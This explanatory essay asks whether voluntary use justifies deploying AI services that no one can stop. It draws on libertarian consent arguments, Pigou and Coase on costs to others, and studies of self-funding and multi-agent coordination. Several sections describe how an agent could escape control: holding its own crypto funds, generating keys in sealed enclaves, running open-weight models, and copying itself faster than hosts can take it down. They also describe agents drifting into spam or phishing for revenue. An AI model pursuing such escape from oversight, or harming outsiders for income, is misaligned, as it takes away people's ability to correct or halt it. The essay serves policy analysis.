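# Whether voluntary use justifies deploying AI services that nobody can control

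## What an uncontrollable AI service is and who is affected by it

An uncontrollable AI service is an AI system that people can use but that no single party can practically stop, change or reverse once it is running. Most AI services are controllable because a company runs them on machines it owns or rents and can switch them off at any time. Since about 2024, developers have been combining AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) with cryptocurrency technology, and some of them want services that neither a platform nor a government can shut down. Defenders of such services often reply to critics that nobody has to use them. Whether that reply is good enough depends on whom the service affects and how much control anyone keeps over it.

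Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails from AI agents asking for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the agents came from iLands, a company that describes itself as a "user-generated agent network". Many offered to write articles for a fee. One agent, called Yun, had a profile picture that looked like a preteen child. It wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that its budget shrank with every action.

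The deployer is the person or body that launches a service, whether or not it keeps control afterwards. Here that is iLands, perhaps together with whoever set Yun up. Users are the people who opt in, meaning they choose the service when they could have declined it. Here they are the people who create agents on the platform and anyone who knowingly buys an article from one. Some people may deal with the service without knowing it. The emails disclosed in the subject line that an AI agent had sent them, but a hurried reader who saw only a human name and a child's face might still pay. That reader would have chosen to pay, but not to use an AI service. Bystanders make no choice at all. They include the Futurism journalists and any human freelancer whose pitch sits unread among the machine-written ones.

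Bystanders and people who unknowingly deal with a service are third parties, because the service affects them and they did not opt in to it. A service can affect third parties even if it has no bad purpose. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on software, looked into a thank-you email that the programmer Rob Pike received from an AI agent on Christmas Day 2025. The non-profit Sage had told a group of agents to do random acts of kindness, and the agents had started emailing strangers.

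### Degrees of control

Nothing suggests that the iLands agents are uncontrollable. Yun's budget is internal to the platform, so presumably the company can end Yun by declining to refill it. But control is a matter of degree, and someone who can stop an agent may not be able to change it or reverse what it has done. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent about $450,000 worth instead. Its operator may well have been able to switch it off at any moment, but only the recipient could return the money.

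One important kind of case is the self-sovereign agent, an AI agent that holds its own funds and keys and can pay for its own operation without a human sponsor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels on the way to such an agent.

A Level 1 agent can browse, write code and use online services, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can easily stop it by ending the process or cancelling the passwords.

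A Level 2 agent pays its own way. It controls its own funds, and over some period (a day, say, or a week) its expected revenue is at least equal to its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The costs are running the language model, outside tools, rented computing and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. The margin can be tight. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a separate model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have roughly $32 left for everything else on the list. Yun, with no orders, falls well short. Even a rich Level 2 agent runs in one place, so whoever hosts it can still turn it off.

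A Level 3 agent avoids depending on a single host by copying itself. It rents new machines, moves its keys and memory to them, and keeps running there. It persists only if new copies start faster than people take them down.

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

An agent that copies itself faster than its copies are shut down can still die out. Suppose each copy starts new ones at twice the rate at which hosts find and close it. The number of copies grows on average, but in the simplest mathematical model, a family that begins with one copy still dies out half the time, because hosts may close the first few copies before they have replaced themselves. With ten copies running, the chance of extinction falls below one in a thousand, so the agent is easiest to stop early. The takedown rate also depends on how hard hosts and governments try, so the same agent could be at Level 3 in one year and not in the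 next.

At Level 4 the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the revisions, and withdraws the ones that fail. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent keeps going regardless of what its developer now wants. The agents they describe keep the top-level goal that the developer gave them, such as earning money, and change only how they pursue it, so continuing need not involve disobedience.

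The scale is useful, but real systems don't always reach its levels in order, and a program can be very hard to stop without being an agent.

### Where the points of control go

An ordinary online service depends on a bank, a hosting company, the firm that supplies the language model, and the developers who can rewrite the code, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Technologies that make services hard to control remove this dependence.

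A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers follow a shared rule for accepting new entries, and once they have accepted one, nobody can practically erase it. Spending money on a blockchain requires a private key, a secret number that authorises payments, but not a bank. Software can hold a key as easily as a person can. Marino and Juels explain that banks and governments can freeze an ordinary bank account, halt a transfer or demand to know who the customer is, but generally can't do these things on a blockchain. Giving an agent an unrestricted key is still a design choice. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits and emergency revocation, so that a person can let an agent pay for things without giving it full control of their money.

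A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written and that usually nobody, including its author, can alter, even to fix a mistake. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that when The DAO, an investment fund run as a smart contract, went wrong in 2016, halting it took a contested split of the whole network. People were able to stop it, but only after a great many of them agreed, which is why the definition of an uncontrollable service refers to a *single* party and to what is *practical*.

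A crypto token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. Almost anybody can issue one without asking a bank or a stock exchange, so an agent can raise money from strangers instead of relying on a sponsor. However, token prices swing wildly, which makes it hard to cover expenses. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It allows an agent to save and spend without using an exchange that turns crypto into ordinary money, where identity checks tend to happen. The companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, which restores a point of control. Marino and Juels doubt that this control is very effective, because stablecoins remain popular with money launderers.

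The last piece is the sealed hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, a section of a processor that not even the machine's owner can look into or tamper with. If an agent generates its key inside an enclave, nobody, including the deployer, can extract the key or sign in the agent's place. Someone can still unplug the machine, so developers look to decentralised computing networks, in which many owners rent out hardware for cryptocurrency and an agent with funds can buy computing time elsewhere. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how these parts fit together. It also notes that a company that supplies a language model over the internet can halt an agent by closing its account, but not if the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

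### How close real systems come

The famous example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher, built on an open-weight model and set posting on Twitter, now X, in June 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Other people then created a token, GOAT, in response to its posts, and Hu and colleagues put the token's peak value at $1 billion. They also describe Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet, but other accounts differ. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, credits it only with "limited autonomy" to post. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* calls it semi-autonomous. Ayrey, who was in a position to know, wrote in a post quoted by IQ Wiki that he managed the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. If he is right, Truth Terminal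 was a Level 1 agent at that time.

Spore.fun went further. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which supplies computing in enclaves, developed it as an arena where AI agents compete and reproduce. Each agent has its own wallet and begins by issuing a token that funds its upkeep. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. Once the token's notional total value reaches $500,000, the agent can produce two offspring, and holders of the parent's token vote on what the offspring will be like. Weak agents drop out. This looks like Level 3 behaviour, but it relies on a weak form of Level 2, because the income depends on people continuing to want the tokens. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that the team had added an off switch, so that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks.

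Most agents in this area are easier to control than either. *Trustless Autonomy* quotes another developer, who expected most of today's agents to "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (an API lets one program use another, here often a company's language model). In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list as a misconception the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent independent. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking, but the people who run its servers can still shut them down.

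Market studies also suggest that an agent registered on a blockchain can still have an owner who could control it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) started from more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and looked closely at ten that invest money; most of the agents did not carry out trades on their own. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry of agents and found that on Ethereum, a large blockchain, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents.

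The self-funding condition looks closer to being met than it did a year or two ago. Qu and colleagues could cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a roasting business for 90 days and made an average net income of $15,925, while access to the model cost about $42. The income was simulated and the access fee was real, so this is evidence that a model can manage an established business. Finding customers who would rather not hear from it may be harder, as Yun's 26 days suggest.

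Evidence on whether AI models can copy themselves is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models copied themselves to other machines in tests. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), weighed two conflicting studies from 2025, neither of which showed sustained replication under realistic conditions.

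As of December 2026, somebody can usually stop these services, provided that person is still there and paying attention. This condition may matter more than the technology. In a piece of speculative design, Hu and Fangting imagine agents whose owners die or lose their keys. Such an agent, they write, "can only go bankrupt", and anyone who tops up its wallet can revive it. A service could become uncontrollable without anybody deciding that it should.

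### What voluntary use is supposed to show

Three questions about voluntary use are easily confused. The first is whether it is *necessary*, meaning that it would be wrong to deploy a service that people had no choice about using. For commercial services the answer is probably yes, but a flood siren serves people who never signed up for it, and few of them object. The second is whether voluntary use *counts in favour* of a service. It surely does, because willing users are some evidence that the service does them good, and their choices deserve respect even when it doesn't. The third question, which is the contested one, is whether voluntary use is *sufficient* by itself to make deployment permissible.

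You can answer yes to the first two questions and no to the last. For example, a band needs willing musicians, and their enthusiasm counts in the band's favour, but it doesn't settle whether they may rehearse at three in the morning in a block of flats, where the neighbours would hear them.

Defenders of uncontrollable services can appeal to voluntary use in two ways. According to the consent argument, a service is justified because all its users chose it *and* it infringes no one else's rights. According to the sufficiency claim, which is stronger, voluntary use alone justifies deployment, whatever happens to third parties. Anyone making the consent argument must explain which rights third parties have and whether the service respects them. The sufficiency claim requires no such explanation, so it is simpler to state but much harder to believe. The two are easy to confuse because "nobody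 is forced to use it" can express either.

Third parties can lose in three ways, and the most obvious is direct harm. An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity brings to someone who had no part in the decision. An unwanted email is a very small one, but larger ones are easy to imagine. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to whatever pays may turn to spam or phishing, even if its deployer intended something harmless, because these can pay better than honest work.

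Other losses are pecuniary externalities, which are effects on others that work only through prices, such as lost customers or a fall in the value of what they own. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down wages for routine online work, especially entry-level and mid-level remote programming. Suppose a freelancer loses a client to a cheaper agent. Nobody has defrauded the freelancer or touched their property, the client is better off, and human competitors take clients from one another every day. It is much less clear than in the case of fraud whether such a loss gives anyone grounds for complaint.

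The remaining worry is that people opt in to a service as it is when they choose it, but an agent that rewrites its own code or builds up funds it can use may be able to do much more a year later. Early users could then be supporting something they would have turned down, and third parties could face risks that nobody foresaw at launch.

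## The case that voluntary use is enough

Suppose someone launches a self-sovereign agent that translates documents for a dollar a page, and no single party can readily switch it off. People who want a translation can pay for one, and everybody else can ignore the service. A libertarian would probably say that the deployer didn't need anyone's permission to launch it.

Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over their own bodies, labour and property, and that nobody, not even a government, may use force against someone who respects those rights in others. Applied to the translation agent, their argument has four premises:

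1. A competent adult may waive their own claims.
2. Users of the service use it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge.
3. The service infringes no third party's rights.
4. Where an activity infringes no one's rights, no one may forbid it.

It follows that no one may forbid the service.

A claim here is something one person can demand of another, such as the repayment of a loan. If users have knowingly waived whatever claims the service would otherwise infringe (premises 1 and 2), then it doesn't infringe their rights. Premise 3 covers everyone else, so the service infringes nobody's rights, and premise 4 then rules out a ban. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

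The conclusion also covers only what others may forbid. It leaves open whether launching the service was wise or considerate. Sage's agents may not have infringed anyone's rights when they sent thank-you emails to strangers at Christmas, but a libertarian could still think Sage should have known better.

### Giving up a claim

Premise 1 has a long history in law. The Roman jurist Ulpian held that no injury is done to a person who consents, and later lawyers turned this into the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*. In English law it is a complete defence, so a defendant who establishes it pays no damages. For example, a boxer can't sue over an ordinary punch.

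Courts apply the maxim narrowly. The defendant has to show that the claimant knew the nature and extent of the risk and also agreed, in words or by conduct, to bear the loss. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver injured the man who was teaching her. He knew that learners have accidents, but he had asked beforehand whether the insurance covered him, which suggests he had not agreed to go without compensation. Consent is also limited in scope, so a boxer accepts punches but not a blow from an iron bar. And courts rarely accept the defence against an employee, who may have put up with a danger to keep a job.

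Even so, an adult can waive a great deal. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man drove a drunk friend to an airfield, helped him start his plane, and flew with him. The plane crashed, killing the pilot. The passenger sued the pilot's estate and lost.

If the plane in that case had come down on a farmhouse, the farmer could still have sued, because the farmer hadn't agreed to anything. And the passenger's willingness did not make it lawful to fly drunk. The maxim helps a court decide who can recover damages afterwards. It supports premise 1, but not premise 3, about third parties, or premise 4, about what the state may forbid.

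Some philosophers explain why consent has this power by appealing to self-ownership, the thesis that each person is "the morally rightful owner of himself", as G. A. Cohen puts it in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*. If you own a bicycle, you can ride it, lend it, or let a friend take it apart, and other people need your permission to do any of this. On this view, you have the same authority over your body and your labour, so when you waive a right over them, you are giving permission as their owner.

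Cohen, a critic of libertarianism, took this thesis to be the foundation of the best-known libertarian book, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). That may overstate its role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the common view that Nozick explicitly built his doctrine on self-ownership comes mostly from Cohen. Nozick himself describes a line around each person that others may not cross without permission, and writes that "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that you can't authorise someone to kill you, because you have no right to kill yourself. Nozick thinks that you may permit anyone to do anything to you, unless you have "acquired an obligation to some third party" not to allow it, so even his statement of premise 1 mentions third parties.

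John Stuart Mill (1859) draws the limit more tightly in *On Liberty*, where he argues that the law is right to void a contract to sell oneself into slavery. We leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all his future liberty. Mill adds that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of any agreement that isn't about money. Paying a dollar for a translation comes nowhere near this limit, since the customer can walk away. A service that locked up its users' savings under rules that nobody could change would come closer, although Mill's exception for money might allow it.

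### Free, voluntary and undeceived

Mill also gives the classic wording of premise 2. He argues that society should leave alone conduct that affects only the person who engages in it, or that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". He extends this freedom to groups of adults, who may combine for any purpose that doesn't harm others, provided nobody has forced or deceived them into joining.

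The restriction to adults matters because a translation agent that accepts payment from any crypto wallet can't easily tell an adult from a child. Most of its customers may satisfy premise 2 while others don't.

Mill's examples suggest a fairly low standard for how much a user must know. If you see a man about to step onto a bridge you know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, you may grab him. Mill thinks this doesn't really infringe his liberty, because freedom means being able to do what you want, and the man doesn't want to fall into the water. If the bridge is only risky, you may warn him, but you have to let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk. Similarly, Mill thinks the law may require sellers to label poisons, since no buyer can want to be ignorant of what they contain, but it shouldn't always require a doctor's certificate to buy them.

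On this standard, the translation agent's customers need a warning about the dangers, but they don't have to understand private keys or sealed hardware. The deployer might warn them that the agent sometimes mistranslates numbers and that nobody will refund them when it does. A deployer who knows the dangers can give such a warning easily enough.

### Why no one may forbid it

Libertarians disagree with most other people about premise 4, and the least controversial support for it is anti-paternalism. Mill argues that the only good reason to compel an adult is to prevent harm to others. We may reason or plead with a man who is harming himself, but we may not force him to stop. Nozick agrees that the state may not prohibit activities for people's own good. On this view, if the only objection to the translation agent is that its customers would be better off with a human translator, that objection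 doesn't justify a ban.

Anti-paternalism deals with harm to users. Premise 4 also rules out bans that aim at some wider social good. To argue for this, Nozick imagines a socialist society that has given everyone a fair share of resources. One resident melts down some of his belongings and builds a machine. He offers his neighbours a weekly philosophy lecture if they will crank the handle, and then he trades what the machine makes. Private industry has now appeared without anyone stealing or cheating. Nozick says that to prevent it, the society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". In his better-known example, basketball fans make Wilt Chamberlain rich at a quarter a ticket.

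The phrase jokingly borrows from the usual defence of sexual freedom, but its point is serious. People who think the state should stay out of what consenting adults do in the bedroom should explain why it may intervene once money changes hands. In Robson's summary of Nozick's position, justice permits any outcome that results from just exchanges of justly acquired resources. For Nozick, even a real loss to other people isn't enough to justify a ban. An act has to cross the boundary of someone's rights before "the question of its prohibition" can "even arise".

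Mill gives the consent argument much less support than Nozick does, though its defenders sometimes cite the two together. Mill writes that "trade is a social act", because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests, and he concludes that selling falls in principle within society's jurisdiction. He favoured free trade for its results, since competition makes goods cheaper and better, and he says expressly that this case rests on different grounds from the principle of individual liberty. He accepts that the state may in principle act to prevent the adulteration of goods and require employers to protect workers in dangerous jobs.

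So Mill gives the translation agent's deployer no special right to sell. He is much more protective of customers. He objects to laws that make a product impossible or difficult to obtain, such as Maine's prohibition of alcohol, because they infringe the buyer's liberty. A defence of the agent on Mill's principles would therefore have to start from the liberty of the people who want translations.

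Users' freedom doesn't obviously carry over to the deployer. Mill is sure that people must be free to gamble in their own homes, but he is unsure whether anyone should be free to keep a gambling-house, and so make a living by encouraging them. He sets out the arguments on both sides and declines to decide whether the law may punish the keeper while the gamblers go free. A deployer who profits from willing users is in a similar position to the keeper, at least if people tend to regret using the service.

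Mill and Nozick disagree about the basis of liberty as well as about trade. Mill renounces any appeal to "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". He defends liberty because he thinks it serves people's permanent interests, so evidence that a service does great harm to outsiders counts directly against the service. Nozick would first ask whether the harm infringes a right.

### What users know and regulators don't

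Users also know things about their own lives that nobody else does. A small importer who pays an AI service to translate forty pages of customs forms knows what a mistake would cost and whether a human translator could finish by Thursday. Mill argues that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". For this argument to hold, users only have to be better placed to judge than the official who would decide for them, as importers usually are with their own customs forms.

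Markets then put this private knowledge to use because, as Nozick notes, prices transmit scattered information and coordinate what people do. If importers start paying two dollars a page instead of one, other developers learn that translation is worth supplying, without having to know anything about customs forms. An official who had to approve each use in advance would first have to collect all this information.

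This argument is strong for users but weaker for everyone else, because a price reflects what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept. If the agent advertises by filling strangers' inboxes, neither the price of a translation nor the agent's sales figures will reflect the strangers' annoyance.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, also the title of his 2014 book. He thinks that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models without asking first, that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to stop them, and that society can deal with most problems if they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators have to show in advance that a product is safe. He objects that nobody can pass such a test for a genuinely new product, since people find out what it does mainly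 by using it. He credits permissionless innovation with much of the commercial internet's early success in the United States.

The harms of precaution are also easy to overlook. Someone whose contract is ruined by the translation agent can complain, but if a licensing board prevents the agent from existing, the importer it would have saved a thousand dollars never learns of the missed savings.

But Thierer treats permissionless innovation as a default, with an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. So he doesn't hold that voluntary use alone justifies deployment. His advice to fix problems later also assumes that someone will be able to fix them. That is normally a safe assumption for a website, but it may not be for an agent that nobody can stop.

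### Who makes the argument about AI

In 2024, the journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox that AI companies need the public's permission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose reasoning machine that surpasses humans. Samuel considers the objection that the public has already given permission by using the companies' products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and many of them found it useful.

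Samuel replies that consent normally means informed consent, and that many users don't know, for example, how much energy these systems consume. People may also feel they have little choice. Samuel would rather not be on X, but stays because it seems important for a journalist's work. And a person who agrees to use a chatbot hasn't necessarily agreed to the larger project of building AGI.

The energy example doesn't really threaten premise 2, that users choose with adequate knowledge. A data centre's emissions mostly affect other people, so a user who doesn't know about the emissions can still waive her own claims. If the emissions infringe anyone's rights, they threaten premise 3.

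Libertarians also have an answer about pressure. Nozick holds that a choice is forced only when other people have deliberately narrowed the options by threatening force they have no right to use, so limited options alone don't make it forced. By that definition, editors who prefer journalists with an account on X don't force anyone to join, because they threaten no one. English judges, who doubt that workers freely accept dangerous conditions, apply a less demanding definition. How many users count as volunteers depends heavily on which definition is right.

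Samuel's point about AGI is the most damaging. Agreeing to one thing a company does isn't agreeing to a much bigger thing it is also doing, just as a boxer who agrees to be punched hasn't agreed to be hit with an iron bar. But this point concerns only what users agreed to. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, the world had about eight billion people, so for every user there were roughly 79 others who had agreed to nothing.

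Some critics think that people other than the users should have had a say. Émile P. Torres complains in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. Samuel quotes a Roman proverb that what touches all should be decided by all. Nozick replies that if four men propose to the same woman, her decision will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. His reply works because none of the suitors has a right to marry her, so it wouldn't help a deployer whose service did infringe people's rights.

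Samuel attributes the view that use is consent to "some" people, without naming them. Libertarians who write about AI tend to defend a more careful view. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, sets out measures such as keeping track of chips and building kill-switches into hardware. A libertarian reply, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), calls this authoritarian and proposes voluntary measures instead, including competing private certifiers, liability insurance, and personal "Guardian" agents that would protect their owners. It concedes that central control would work faster in an acute crisis, but argues that decentralised safety would hold up better in the long term. This position is very different from the claim that voluntary use is enough,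 since someone who wants insurers to give early warning of danger presumably doesn't think that willing customers are all that matters.

### Without premise 3

The sufficiency claim is what you get if you delete premise 3 and keep the conclusion. The argument is then no longer valid. Premises 1 and 2 show that *users* have no complaint, while premise 4 applies only where *nobody* has one. To close the gap, a defender would have to replace premise 4 with something stronger:

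4*. Where an activity infringes no user's rights, no one may forbid it.

This is very hard to believe. A website that matched contract killers with customers would easily satisfy 4*, because the killers and the customers would all be willing.

More consent doesn't help, because people can waive only their own claims. A householder can invite a demolition crew to knock down her own house, but her consent doesn't cover the house next door. In the same way, a million willing customers can't waive the claim of a neighbour who hasn't consented.

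Most libertarian philosophers would agree that infringements of third parties' rights matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick's minimal state has only one job, protecting people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. That state would have much less to do if infringements of third parties' rights didn't matter. Nozick writes that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, "but not in your chest". Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, still held that nobody may aggress against another person or their property. Self-ownership also protects third parties, since they own themselves too.

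Nozick worries about third parties even in a case where nobody uses force. Suppose a rich man buys all the land around his enemy's house. Every seller is willing, and every sale is fair, but the enemy can no longer leave home without trespassing. Nozick admits this is a difficulty for libertarians who would make all roads private. He would solve it by limiting what people may acquire and transfer, so he doesn't think the sellers' consent is enough to justify the purchases.

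The sufficiency claim probably gets its appeal from cases in which premise 3 is too obviously true to mention. When two people play chess by post, "nobody forced them" does seem to settle the matter. Nozick's phrase "between consenting adults" has the same effect, because it suggests an act that, like the lectures and the handle-cranking, affects only the people taking part. If the machine filled a neighbour's bedroom with smoke, the people cranking it would be just as willing, but we would also want to know what the neighbour thought.

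Someone who says that nobody has to use the translation agent may well be thinking of the chess game, and may be right. If so, they are relying on the claim that the agent infringes no outsider's rights, and whether it does depends on which rights outsiders have. Human translators will lose work to it, but Mill thought that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared this loss unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. Strangers may also receive its advertising. One libertarian might regard a flood of unwanted email as a trespass on the recipient's property, while another might regard it as a nuisance that anyone with an inbox has to put up with. The two could agree about premises 1, 2 and 4 and still disagree about whether anyone may shut the agent down.

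## The case that costs to others defeat the argument

Most economists would start with harm rather than rights. They would add up the harm the translation agent's unwanted email does to its recipients and compare the total with the service's value to its users. If the harm is greater, the service is harmful on balance, however happy its users are.

### Private gain and social cost

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguishes the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which also counts the effects on everyone else. The two differ when someone who serves a paying customer also affects other people, and it isn't practical to charge them for the benefit or compensate them for the harm. For example, a landowner keeps game for shooting, and rabbits overrun the farm next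 door.

The gap matters because people base their decisions on the private product. An earlier chapter of *The Economics of Welfare* argues that total output is largest when the last unit of resources adds the same *social* value in every use. But investors move resources until their private returns are equal, so too much goes into activities whose costs fall on others.

Suppose the translation agent has 1,000 users, who each use it once and gain $100 after paying a fee that just covers the cost of running it. Each use also imposes an expected cost of $0.50 on each of 300 outsiders, through junk email and a small risk of fraud.

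- Gain to the user: $100
- Cost to outsiders: 300 × $0.50 = $150
- Net effect of one use: $100 − $150 = −$50
- Net effect of 1,000 uses: −$50,000

Everyone who uses the agent opts in gladly, and each use costs an outsider at most fifty cents on average. But if the same 300 people bear the cost each time, they each lose $500.

Better information wouldn't solve this. A user who knew exactly what the agent did to outsiders would still be $100 better off for using it. Popularity increases the loss, because each additional willing user adds another $50.

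Real users would differ in how much they gain. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between nothing and $200, so that the average is still $100. Everyone with something to gain opts in, and the total loss is still about $50,000. But about 250 of the users gain more than the $150 that their use costs other people. If only those 250 used the agent, society would be about $6,250 better off. The loss comes from the other 750, who gain less than their use costs other people.

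Pigou's remedy is a tax. If each use were taxed at $150, the 250 people who gain more than that would continue and the rest would stop. He mentions special taxes on alcohol and the British duty on petrol, which helped pay for the roads that cars wore out. He also explains that a better contract between buyer and seller can't do the same job, because the harm falls on people outside the contract.

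The example is more troubling if the people harmed are also users. In the version where everyone gains $100, if each use costs $0.50 to each of 300 *other users*, the average user gains $100 from their own use and loses $150 from other people's. All 1,000 opt in, and on average they end up $50 worse off than if the agent had never existed. Nobody has to use the agent, but a person who declines gives up the $100 and still loses the $150.

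Which premise of the libertarian argument a critic should reject depends on what rights outsiders have. A critic who thinks outsiders have a right not to bear such costs can reject premise 3, that the service infringes no third party's rights. A critic who doubts that fifty cents' worth of junk email infringes a right has to reject premise 4 instead, and say that the state may sometimes restrict an activity because it does more harm than good. Mill might well agree with that, but Nozick would not.

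### Whether the parties can bargain

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), the best-known reply to Pigou, argues that harm is reciprocal. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, protecting the doctor harms the confectioner. Coase concludes that the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm, whoever causes it.

He then argues that the two sides can often work this out themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third costs him the $3 he could have had. Either way, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the herd ends up the same size under either rule.

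Sometimes the cheapest solution is for the victim to avoid the harm. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer makes $2 a year from a piece of land where cattle destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, both would do better if he gave the farmer $2.50 to leave the land unplanted. Similarly, suppose a $20 email filter would protect each of the 300 outsiders completely. The filters would cost $6,000 in total, and the users could keep their $100,000 of gains. That is much better than banning the agent, though it leaves open who should pay for the filters.

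If a single outsider bore the whole $150 cost of a use, she could offer the user $120 not to go ahead. The user would be $20 better off than with the translation, the outsider would be $30 better off, and neither would need a regulator.

With 300 outsiders, the same deal needs forty cents from each. Few people would answer an email over forty cents. Each would also prefer to let the others pay, because everyone benefits if the use stops, whether or not they contributed.

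Giving outsiders a veto doesn't remove the difficulty, because it might block a use that was worth its full cost. A user who stood to gain $200 could afford to pay all 300 people their fifty cents, but every one of them would have to agree, and the last to sign could hold out for most of the remaining $50.

Coase points out that people who want to make a deal have to find one another, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He calls the assumption that these steps are free "very unrealistic". He thinks government regulation may well do better than bargaining when smoke affects a large number of people.

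An uncontrollable AI service makes bargaining even harder. An expected cost of fifty cents might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500 to fraud. The people who will lose the money don't find out until it is gone, when it is too late to bargain.

It is also unclear whom the people harmed would bargain with. A deployer who has given up control can't sell a promise to change the service. Users could promise to stop, but new users can turn up, and paying people not to use something gives others a reason to start. Coase admits that a rancher might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but he treats this as manoeuvring before a lasting agreement. If anyone can join the service, there may never be a lasting agreement. An agent that holds its own money could accept a payment to leave someone alone, but it might then learn that pestering people brings in money.

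In another of Coase's private solutions, one firm owns both sides of the problem. Someone who owned both the ranch and the farm would take the lost crops into account without bargaining with anyone. This works because the owner can tell both sides what to do, and nobody can do that with an uncontrollable service.

### Agents that bargain for us

AI might make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents can lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, though they may also cause congestion. If everyone had an agent, 300 agents might settle a forty-cent deal in seconds. Each outsider would still be tempted to let the others pay, but the work of arranging the deal would no longer be the obstacle.

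Some direct evidence on how agents handle competing interests comes from Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in which several people depend on something there isn't enough of:

- Between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing.
- Four programmers want their changes merged into shared software before a deadline, with only one or two machines to test them on.
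- Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to fit them in.
- Groups of up to sixteen people share a food order or a booking.

In each setting, the researchers compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, and they tested up to five leading models. These are the results in three of the settings for one of them, Claude Opus 5, when the team's agents could send one another messages:

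| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Software changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

The fourth setting measured whether the final order or booking honoured one person's request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease has left a note saying that two plain side dishes are enough for him, so that the budget can go on his colleagues' dinners. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did.

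The teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value when their agents could not send messages. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

The agents often had the information they needed but failed to use it. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered, depending on the model.

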